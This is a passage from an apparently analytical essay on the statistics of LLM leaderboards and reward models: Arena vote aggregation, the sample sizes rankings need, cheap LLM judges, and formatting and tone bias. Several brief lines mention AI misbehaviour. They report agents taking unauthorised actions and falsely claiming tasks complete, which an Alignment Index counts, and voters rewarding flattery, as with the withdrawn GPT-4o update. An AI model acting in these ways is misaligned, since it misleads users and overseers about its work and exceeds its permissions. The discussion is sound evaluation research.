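The cancellation figure is weak evidence that voters have different tastes. If votes on a pair of models split 64 to 36, then 36 votes on each side cancel, which is 72% of the total. Models 100 points apart would produce that split even if every voter had the same tastes, because the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer. Arena also tends to match models of similar strength, which increases the share of votes that cancel.

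The wide spread is doubtful for another reason. Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to any group with at least 50 votes, and 50 votes can't pin down scores for 52 models. A model that has won all of its few battles has no finite best-fitting score at all. Random groups of votes produced much narrower spreads, which is some evidence that language matters, provided those groups were equally small. Moondra and colleagues also tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which flatters the small groups most. (They read a 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place as a 53% chance of winning, nearly a coin toss. On Arena's scale it is 57%, which a leaderboard with millions of votes can easily detect.)

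The proposed alternative to a single ranking is a small portfolio of rankings. At a threshold of 0.35, for example, a ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the model that won it at least a 65% chance. A greedy algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes at a threshold where the global ranking covered 21%.

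But a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the portfolio fits it. Two very confident rankings in opposite orders would cover every vote, including votes decided by coin toss. At a threshold of 0.35, the algorithm chose rankings fitted to Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian questions about specialist knowledge. These are probably overconfident rankings, fitted to few votes, that disagree enough for one of them to fit almost any vote, rather than the five main kinds of preference among voters.

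Moondra and colleagues also assembled portfolios of models, and a portfolio of six covered about twice as many votes as the global top six. However, each voter had seen only two models, so the researchers used the same group rankings to infer what the voter would think of the others. A short list of models with different strengths may still be more useful than the top six, which are often close relatives, but the 96% isn't good evidence of how well such a list would serve people.

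*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that language groups differ, because it tests its method on held-back votes. For the five most contested pairs of arena models, two votes drawn from different language groups had a 42% to 47% chance of coming from groups that favoured opposite models. English speakers usually favoured one model and speakers of languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian the other. These are the most extreme pairs, so the typical figure must be lower. When Khalaf and colleagues chose models to protect the worst-served language group, that group's win rate also rose on the held-back votes, while the best-served groups did modestly worse. The gain should not have carried over if the differences were only noise.

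### Cycles and copies

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Then model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1, each with two thirds of the votes. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split in every matchup.

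Khalaf and colleagues use an example with two groups. On English prompts, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each time with 80% of the votes. Spanish prompts produce a cycle, in which model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1, again with 80% each time. If 49% of prompts are English, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 in the pooled votes, by 50.6% to 49.4%. A Bradley-Terry ranking still puts model 1 first and model 3 last, because model 3 loses heavily to model 2.

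Their alternative, the maximal lottery, comes from voting theory. It gives each model a probability of being chosen, such that the chosen model wins at least half the time on average against any fixed rival. In the example, it picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each and model 2 1% of the time. If the English share rises two points to 51%, model 1 beats both of the others and the lottery always picks it, so this method can be more sensitive to the mix than an ordinary ranking.

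Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result across plausible mixes. If the mix could be anything from all English to all Spanish, the best lottery in the example picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. This wins at least 40% against any rival in either language, whereas model 1 alone could fall to 20%. On the arena data, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no rival had a majority against it in the pooled votes and there was no cycle at the top. The robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Its result can also be read as a list of models worth keeping available.

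Near-copies of a model can also distort a Bradley-Terry ranking. In the earlier example with A, B and C, B came first because it beat C so heavily. If two near-copies of B are added, with equal votes on every pair, A moves into first place. Half of B's battles are now against its own copies, which it beats only 50% of the time, and battles against C make up a smaller share of its record. Giving every pair equal weight doesn't prevent this, because each copy adds its own pairs. If Bradley-Terry described the votes exactly, adding copies would not change any model's strength, so the ranking would not be distorted. Maximal lotteries avoid the problem whether or not Bradley-Terry fits the votes, because exact copies share the original's probability.

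Redundant prompts are a different problem, which maximal lotteries don't solve. Two hundred copies of the strawberry question shift the prompt mix toward spelling puzzles just as two hundred different spelling puzzles would. Arena's cap on repeated prompts limits the effect, but it counts only identical prompts, so rewordings can get through. Whether repeats should count less is also debatable. If thousands of people really want help with the same tax form, a score meant to reflect ordinary use should include them all, whereas most people who ask the strawberry question are presumably testing the model.

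### The same averaging inside a reward model

Developers also pool raters' choices when they train a reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's profession. It proves that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning combines raters' choices by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each option by its average share of the votes against the others.

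Suppose raters rank three replies to someone worried about a new mole. X is brief reassurance, Y adds the warning signs that should send the person to a doctor, and Z is a page of possible diagnoses. 60% of the raters are laypeople who rank the replies X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% are clinicians who rank them Y, Z, X.

| Reply | Votes against X | Votes against Y | Votes against Z | Average |
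|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If every pair comes up equally often, the reward model scores Y highest, although most raters prefer X. Y, the compromise, is probably the best answer here, but it wins only if Z is in the data. Without Z, the raters would choose X over Y by 60% to 40%. The laypeople could also make X win by pretending to prefer Z to Y, which would cut Y's average to 40%. *Distributional Preference Learning* points out this incentive to misreport.

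*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that rewards can also depend on how many versions of each answer happen to be in the sample, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. In the mole example, adding three paraphrases of X puts X ahead of Y. The paper describes a weighted form of the Bradley-Terry objective in which an extra near-copy should barely change the other answers' rewards.

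Pooled votes also understate strong preferences. Suppose 60% of people gain 3 units of value from answer P compared with answer Q, while the other 40% lose 10, on a scale where a difference of 3 means a 95% chance of voting for the answer they value more. P then wins 57% of the votes, although switching everyone from Q to P makes people worse off by 2.2 units on average. The people who would lose 10 units are almost certain to vote for Q, but their votes count no more than anyone else's. Social-choice theorists measure this loss by a voting rule's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the highest average value possible and the average value the rule gives people.

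### Splitting the average

The simplest remedy is to publish more than one ranking. In November 2025 Arena added leaderboards for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts, and for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, so a hospital can use the medical ranking and ignore casual prompts. Jung and colleagues go further with an interface that lets users choose and weight topics, read sample prompts and see how the ranking changes. They tested it with ten people, most of whom had worked with AI models. One participant, who was evaluating models for mathematics teaching, removed topics that were too advanced for the students. Another ignored Kimi's perfect record in a mathematics education category because it was based on so few battles.

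Rankings for small categories can mislead users in ways that are easy to miss. In the Italian creative-writing votes, Moondra and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick had beaten GPT-4.1 mini and that o3 had beaten an Amazon Nova model. The Bradley-Terry fit ranked all four in one list, even though no votes compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. Jung and colleagues' interface uses plain win rates, which avoid this problem but don't account for the strength of each model's opponents.

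A more ambitious approach lets a model's strength depend on the prompt, so that θ becomes θ(x). Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that Jung and colleagues mention, does this by producing a separate leaderboard for each prompt. In February 2026 Arena released Max, a router built on more than five million votes that sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best. In the worked example, a router could send medical questions to B and the rest to A, and the overall mix of questions would no longer matter. A prompt-dependent score is close to a reward model, except that it takes the model's name as input instead of the response's text. But it still averages over people who would disagree about the same prompt.

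Developers can train a separate reward model for each group of raters. One trained on clinicians' ratings would rank the mole replies Y, Z, X, and one trained on laypeople's ratings would rank X first. This requires knowing who the raters are. Arena's public data doesn't identify voters, so researchers use the language of the prompt as a proxy. Developers must also decide which reward model to apply to each user, and a worried layperson may be better served by the clinicians' ranking than by their own group's.

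*Distributional Preference Learning* needs no group labels. Its methods estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. X, which most raters put first and the rest put last, should get a wide range, and a developer could train the model to avoid responses with a serious chance of a low score. In the experiments, these methods made chatbots significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

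## How many judgements are needed

Splitting votes by topic, language or group leaves fewer for each ranking. Whether enough remain depends mainly on how far apart the models are, because the number needed grows quickly as they get closer.

### A rule for win rates

If two models meet in n independent battles, the observed win rate will differ a little from the true one, p. The typical size of this error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.5/√n when the models are well matched. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, or 0.98/√n. For the interval to just exclude a tie, that distance has to equal the distance between p and one half, so

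$$n \approx \frac{0.98^2}{(p - \frac{1}{2})^2} \approx \frac{0.96}{(p - \frac{1}{2})^2}$$

On the arena scale, the number of votes needed is about 464,000 divided by the square of the gap in points, provided the gap is small. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the votes needed.

That many votes gives only an even chance of detecting the lead. If the true win rate is exactly at the detection threshold, the observed rate will be closer to one half in about half of all experiments, and the lead will go undetected. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about twice as many votes.

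| Gap in arena points | Win rate | Votes for the interval to just exclude a tie | Votes for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 | 100 |
| 34 (first to fifteenth in November) | 54.9% | 400 | 820 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 7 (first to second in November) | 51.0% | 9,500 | 19,300 |
| 1 | 50.1% | 464,000 | 947,000 |

Careless voters raise all of these numbers. If a tenth of the votes were random, the win rate would move a tenth of the way to one half, and the number of votes needed would rise by 23%. For the same reason, a noisy LLM judge requires more battles than a good one.

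The table also assumes that the two models meet directly. On a leaderboard, most of the evidence about them comes from battles with other models, so each score has its own error. Each model then needs about twice as many votes as in a direct match, if its opponents are of similar strength and their scores are already well known. The average model on Arena's November text leaderboard has been in about 43,000 counted battles, enough for a good chance of detecting a 7-point gap. New models have fewer votes, as Arena points out, and are often at the top. In the software and IT category, Arena had the first two models one point apart after 3,086,586 votes. Telling them apart would take more than 900,000 votes for each, but the average model in that category has about 14,000.

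Arena's leaderboard policy (2026) is to list a public model once its rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes and usually more. By the same arithmetic, a score based on 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. For a model with a score of 1,507, which was fifth place in November, that range would include every score in the top fifteen.

Votes from the same person aren't independent. Someone who likes terse answers will keep favouring the terser model, so their twentieth vote on a pair of models adds less information than their first. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of votes per person and r is the correlation between one person's votes. With 20 votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 4,600 votes are equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones. At that correlation,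 one person's votes can't count for more than ten independent votes (1/r), however many they cast.

### Rare failures

Suppose two models are equal except that one gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 prompts and loses the battle whenever it does. It would otherwise have won half of those battles, so its win rate falls by only 0.005 percentage points, from 50% to 49.995%. By the rule, an interval that just excludes a tie requires 0.96 / 0.00005², or about 384 million votes, more than forty times the number behind the November leaderboard. The model would give about 38,000 disastrous answers while the arena collected those votes. Its score would fall by about 0.03 points, and the leaderboard rounds scores to whole points.

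Looking for the failure directly takes far less work. The chance that n outputs contain no disaster is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 outputs, so someone who inspects that many has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reading them at a minute each would take 500 hours, which a small team could do in about a month.

For a failure rate f, the comparison takes about 3.84/f² votes and the inspection takes about 3/f outputs, so the advantage of inspection grows as failures become rarer. At one failure in 100 prompts, the comparison takes about 38,000 votes and the inspection about 300 outputs.

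An inspector who misses half of the failures has to read about 60,000 outputs instead of 30,000. If voters miss half of them, the drop in the win rate halves and the number of votes needed quadruples to 1.5 billion. If neither the inspector nor the voters can recognise the failure, no number of judgements will reveal it. False alarms are a smaller problem. An inspector who wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will produce about 30 false alarms for every three real failures, and someone can check those 33 answers carefully.

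Finding one failure is also easier than measuring how common failures are. A tester would need roughly 235,000 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that fails once in 10,000 prompts from one that fails twice. A good guess about where failures happen helps more than reading more outputs. If the first model's failures all occur in the 1% of prompts that mention medicines, it fails on one in 100 of those prompts, and 300 outputs from them are usually enough to find a failure.

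Some operators have begun to count failures instead of inferring them from votes. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks agents by failures in real sessions, including unauthorised actions and deceptive claims that a task is complete.

### How few votes can change the leader

Another way to test a ranking is to remove the votes that matter most and see whether the order changes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set is impractical, because a dataset of 57,477 votes has about 1.65 billion pairs alone. They instead used the slope of the Bradley-Terry fit to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the scores without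 them to check that the order changed. The search can miss a smaller set, so the true minimum may be lower than the number it finds.

They applied this to public datasets from several arenas and to MT-bench, a benchmark of 80 carefully written two-part questions. The following removals were enough to change which model ranked first.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
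| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets are very unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model, so each lowers the favourite's score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal would. Removing the two votes moved that version from second place to first, past another version of GPT-4.

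The result mostly means that the two versions were tied for practical purposes, and no one should have treated their order as meaningful. In a contest between only two models, a leader that just passes the 95% test after n votes has 1.96√n more wins than losses. After 4,600 votes that is a margin of 133, which removing two votes couldn't overturn. Huang and colleagues also checked rankings based on confidence intervals and found cases where a model was the sole leader until they removed a few votes. Any cut-off has this weakness, because two intervals that barely avoid overlapping will overlap after a small change. It is therefore sensible to treat close models as tied, even when their intervals don't quite overlap.

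Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench held up better because it uses expert judges and careful prompts. The experts can't be the whole reason, since the ranking was also fairly robust with an LLM judge. MT-bench compares only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would explain much of the difference, since Huang and colleagues find that robustness depends on that gap. In the same study, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a basketball ranking, so this fragility isn't limited to language models.

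### Saving human votes with cheap judges

LLM judges can supply millions of verdicts cheaply, but more verdicts only give a more precise estimate of the judge's average verdict and don't correct its errors. When Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which it scores 79%, the order of the ten best models changed substantially.

The usual way to correct a judge's bias is to have people score a small sample too. Say a judge passes 80% of a model's answers to 10,000 prompts. People also score the answers to 200 of those prompts, and on these the judge's pass rate is five percentage points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is 75%. It is unbiased, but most of its uncertainty comes from the 200 human scores.

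Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. With unlimited judge scores, each human score can do the work of at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

human scores, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones on the same answers. They prove that no unbiased method can do better if the scores are pass or fail and the sample is random. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is right no more often than the model it judges (and at least half the time). The limit is then two, so 500 human labels can at best replace 1,000.

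A model that answers 90% of questions correctly illustrates the reason. A judge that passes every answer is right 90% of the time but provides no information. A real judge with 90% accuracy is more informative, but it makes mistakes as often as the model does. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to a factor of four. Savings can also be larger where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

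In tests on MMLU, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it came close to a factor of two for some models.

The condition about accuracy doesn't suit arena battles well, because a typical model wins only about half of them and even a mediocre judge agrees with people more often than that. The formula still applies, though. If verdicts split evenly, a judge that agrees with people on a share a of battles has a correlation of 2a − 1, so it must agree on more than 85% of battles to save more than half of the human votes. If the low kappas that Kargi and Salinas found are close to the correlations, their judges' verdicts were worth only 2% to 6% more human votes, though the judges still ranked models much as people did. A bias that is the same for every model doesn't change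 the ranking, but we can't be sure that a new model will get the same bias without checking.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) assumes that a correction learned on one model will work for others, and tests that assumption. Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and collected answers from five policies. Three were versions of Llama 3.3 70B (one with a different random seed and one with a different system prompt), one was the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and one was designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1 nano scored all the answers, and scores from GPT-5, which cost 16 times as much, were treated as the true ones. Using a small sample of answers scored by both judges, the method fits a curve that predicts the GPT-5 score from the GPT-4.1 nano score and the answer's length. It then applies the curve to every answer and averages the results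 for each policy.

Calibrating the cheap scores with labels on 5% of the prompts put 99% of pairs of policies in the right order, at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. Averaged over all the sample sizes and labelling rates tested, calibrated scores ordered 94% of pairs correctly, against 91% for the raw scores. Four of the ten pairs included a deliberately bad policy, which should be easy to rank. Calibration made a bigger difference to the confidence intervals, which never contained the true value in 50 repetitions with raw scores but did about 95% of the time with calibrated ones.

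A fourteenfold saving doesn't contradict the limit of two. Dorner and colleagues require a guarantee that each model's estimate is unbiased, whatever errors the judge tends to make, and this takes fresh human scores every time. Landesberg and Narayan reuse one correction, and their saving is for ordering five policies correctly, not for measuring each as precisely as full labelling would. They recommend checking whether the correction carries over to each new policy by collecting 50 to 200 true labels and testing whether the average error is zero. The fourteenfold figure leaves out these checks, which initially add 10% to 20% to the cost. The deliberately bad policy failed the check because its calibrated scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still came last, so the ranking was right, but the method doesn't report a score for it.

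The check could miss smaller biases. If errors on single answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, 200 labels measure the average error only to within about 0.03. A bias of 0.02 would usually pass, and that is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. Because the check uses only averages, a judge that overrates one disastrous answer in 10,000 would also pass. GPT-5 supplied the true scores, so the experiment shows that a cheap model can substitute for an expensive one. Human scores are probably harder to predict but also cost more, so the saving with human judges could be larger or smaller.

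Arena (2026) does something similar on a larger scale with AutoEval scores, introduced on 30 July, which use a reward model in place of human voters until a new model has enough human votes. The new model answers prompts from live battles, and the reward model scores both its answers and the existing responses. The difference in scores is converted into a probability of winning. The usual ranking method combines these probabilities with human votes on the other models. A first ranking takes less than an hour instead of days.

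To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and had it judge models released later. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. The reward model picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. In November's top fifteen, however, no two adjacent models were more than 8 points apart. AutoEval is therefore better suited to drawing up a shortlist, as Arena suggests, than to choosing between the leading models.

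### Labels for a reward model

AutoEval needs few votes on each new model because Arena had already collected millions to train the reward model. Learning to score responses is a much larger task than ranking models. Comparing two models means estimating a single number, and every vote between them helps to estimate it. A reward model has to score new answers to new prompts, so its training data must cover a wide range of both.

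If people prefer brief answers to long ones 60% of the time, it takes 96 votes to establish this under the rule. But they may like brevity in recipes and dislike it in legal advice. With 1,000 kinds of prompt, each with its own 60–40 preference, learning them all separately would take 96,000 votes, and that covers only length. Ten features of an answer with two options each, such as long or short and formal or casual, can combine in 1,024 ways. No dataset covers every combination for every kind of prompt, so a reward model has to generalise. For example, people who dislike padding in advice about cooking probably dislike it in advice about gardening too. Generalising requires far fewer labels, but it will sometimes be wrong, and more votes on cooking won't show which other topics it gets wrong.

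The best way to allocate a fixed number of votes therefore depends on whether they are for a leaderboard or a reward model. The thousandth battle between two models adds as much information to a leaderboard as the first, but the thousandth vote on the same two answers adds almost nothing to a reward model's training data, and a vote on a new prompt would be far more useful.

Arena can list a model with only 1,000 votes, but it trained its text reward model on millions of comparisons and its image reward model on more than 3 million. The text reward model predicts human votes 8% to 10% more accurately than leading LLM judges, including GPT-5. Some of the comparisons carry less information than others, because a tie may mean two good answers or two bad ones, and a vote at the end of a long conversation doesn't show which turn decided it.

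The data also goes out of date. As models improve, obvious mistakes become rarer and the differences that decide a vote become subtler, so old comparisons include few examples of the choices that now matter. Users' expectations change as well. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of how well a trained judge performs on answers from later and earlier models and on unfamiliar questions. Arena keeps its old votes for breadth and trains on recent ones to stay current, so it still needs people to vote on each new generation of models.

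## How length, formatting and tone move both signals

The rules for how many votes a ranking needs assume that voters' mistakes are random and cancel out over many battles. But if voters like bold text and one model always uses it, that preference won't cancel out, because it favors the same model in every battle.

### Noise and bias

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They found that an answer's odds of winning rose 19% with each standard deviation of bold text it had over its rival (roughly, a typical difference between two competing answers). Odds of 1.19 to one mean a win rate of 54.3%, or about 30 arena points (400 × log₁₀ 1.19).

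Suppose two models are equally good, but one always uses more bold text, and voters like how it looks even though it helps nobody.

| Votes | Expected lead of the bolder model | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 points | ±68 |
| 10,000 | 30 points | ±7 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 points | ±0.7 |

Nobody would notice a 30-point error after 100 votes, but after a million votes the confidence interval would exclude the true gap, which is zero. Thirty points is most of the distance between first and fifteenth place on the November leaderboard.

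Suppose instead that each model uses bold text in a random half of its answers. The answer with more bold text still has an advantage in any one battle, but each model gets that advantage equally often, so the ranking is still correct. A reward model trained on the same votes will still learn that bold answers are better. Voters' tastes distort a ranking only when the models have different habits, but can distort a reward model whenever two responses differ, even if the same model wrote both.

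### Style control

Arena's main defence against this kind of bias is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. It adds measured features of the two answers to the ranking regression:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_k z_k\big)$$

As before, θ is a model's strength. Each z says how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ, which the regression estimates from the votes, says how much that difference changes the log-odds of winning. The original version has four features. One is length in tokens, the words and word fragments in which models read and write. The others are the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. For a feature f,

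$$z = \text{standardise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum of the two lengths makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Standardising then rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation.

In the battle about the wine stain, model L had a 36% chance of winning. If its answer was shorter than R's by two standard deviations, the 2024 coefficient for length, 0.249, would lower its log-odds by 0.5 and its chance of winning to about 25%. L's win then raises its score by more because it was less expected. Over many battles, this adjustment raises the scores of models that win with short answers and lowers the scores of models that win with long ones. The adjusted score predicts which model would win if the two answers had the same style.

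When LMSYS first applied the method, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. (Several models were tied for sixth.) The rankings also depended on which features the regression controlled for. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from tenth to eighth with a control for length alone, fell to thirteenth with a control for formatting alone, and stayed tenth with both.

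Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control has been Arena's default since May 2025. They estimated the same coefficients on votes they collected themselves. They had ten AI agents each train a chat model, and visitors compared the models in blind battles. Each agent then received the votes on its model and trained it further before a second round of battles.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
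|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The two rounds took place within weeks of each other, yet bold text had an effect in the first and none in the second. Part of the reason is that the ratings used only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. But long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the regression has to estimate separate effects for features that usually appear together. In the 2024 data, the coefficient for lists was 0.031 with length in the regression and 0.111 without it.

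The combined effect of style is much clearer than the separate effects of its parts. In the first round of RSI Arena, controlling for style cut the spread of the ten models' scores from 365 points to 208. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in that round.

Arena later extended the method to tone, under the name sentiment control. It counted emojis and had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask the model for insults and enjoy them. With tone and emojis in the regression, Grok-3 and the experimental arena version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Users' preference for warmth is more worrying for alignment than their preference for bullet points,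 because it can reward the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

### 137,293 French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues give the most detailed account so far of which features correlate with winning. They took 137,293 decisive French-language votes from Compar:IA, covering 116 models, and reconstructed what each user could see when voting. They then fitted the ranking regression with different sets of features. The figures below show how the odds of winning change when each feature increases by one standard deviation.

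| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

(The last column covers the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. The study also uses plain differences instead of proportional ones, so its figures don't compare directly with Arena's coefficients.)

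Almost every figure shrinks as other features enter the regression, for the same reason that the RSI Arena coefficients were unstable. Bold text and varied vocabulary stay clearly linked to winning throughout. Vocabulary variety is measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. It is almost unrelated to length, but it may partly reflect how specific an answer is, since technical terms and names raise it.

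Averages over all prompts can mislead here too. Code blocks went with 13% higher odds on coding tasks and 6% lower odds on writing tasks, which almost cancel in the table. (The sorting into tasks relied on keywords, so these two figures are rough.)

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the regression with formatting alone, it was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the user voted after a single message, and 7.4% when the user had sent more than one. Adding length and language reduced these figures to 15.8% and 3.1%. The link with vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps a tidy layout impresses users less once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But users choose whether to continue, and only 11% of the battles went beyond one message, so those users may have had different questions.

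Adjusting for formatting alone left the ranking mostly intact, with a correlation of 0.985 between old and new ratings, though Mistral Large still dropped from third place to 24th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Yet adding the other features to formatting only raised the regression's accuracy in predicting the winner of each battle from 63.5% to 64.2%. A slight bias that hardly helps to predict a single vote can still move a model many ranks if it is present in every battle.

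Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that style control makes the ranking agree better with tests of capability that don't depend on votes. One might expect better agreement if style control removes a superficial advantage. They compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of benchmark performance, for the 38 models that appear in both. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after the formatting adjustment and 0.635 after the full one. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks they tried, though every confidence interval included zero.

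This is a weak test. Most of the benchmarks shared fewer than 20 models with the arena. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, and neither model is among the 38. Capability is also only part of what people want, since a model can solve hard physics problems and explain them badly. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. That seems right while nobody knows which ranking is better.

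### Bias or part of quality

The French figures have two possible explanations. Voters may like bold text whatever it says, in which case style control removes a bias. Or better answers may also be better organised, for example with the dose of a medicine in bold so the reader can find it. Style control would then remove part of what made those answers good. Models that formatted more had higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), but both explanations predict that.

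Giving each model its own strength in the regression accounts for habits that run through all of its answers, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the same model may use more bold text when it has more to say. LMSYS similarly pointed out in 2024 that writing out the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

In the first round of RSI Arena, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens and came last. After its agent had seen the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens, and the model's deficit against a fixed reference model shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Many of the original answers were probably incomplete, so the extra length would have improved them. Voters don't always demand more text, though. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference model.

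Arena operators could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing whether each voter sees a model's answer with or without its formatting, keeping the words the same. If bold text alone accounts for the whole 19%, the model's win rate against an equal opponent should differ by about 4.3 percentage points between the two versions. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes roughly 4,200 battles, which is very few for a large arena. If the win rates don't differ, the bold text was only a sign of better content. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues also call for them.

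Even a clear result would not show whether voters are right to care about formatting. If a heading helps readers find a warning in a long answer, they have a good reason to prefer the formatted version. The experimenters would also have to test what readers learned from each version, for instance by asking them what the dose was.

Two small studies have already kept the content fixed, and they give different impressions. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, took pairs with the same content in formatted text and in plain prose. Two people, one of them Soumik, went through 30 pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, and with 60 verdicts the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so they may have had no preference at all. Four of five LLM judges chose the formatted version of the same pairs 73% to 97% of the time.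 The exception was GPT-4o, at 53%. (All five judges date from 2025 or earlier.)

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. When the feature was a list, reward models strongly preferred the answer with the list and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so people must usually have preferred it too. The two studies used different kinds of pairs and very few people, and neither comes close to the experiment an arena could run.

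### When presentation competes with correctness

A preference for tidy answers matters most when the tidier answer is wrong. *DSArena* offers some evidence of this preference in data-analysis reports. After adjusting for the models and eight other features, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, and the same increase in tables multiplied them by 1.58. Word and page counts had no clear independent effect.

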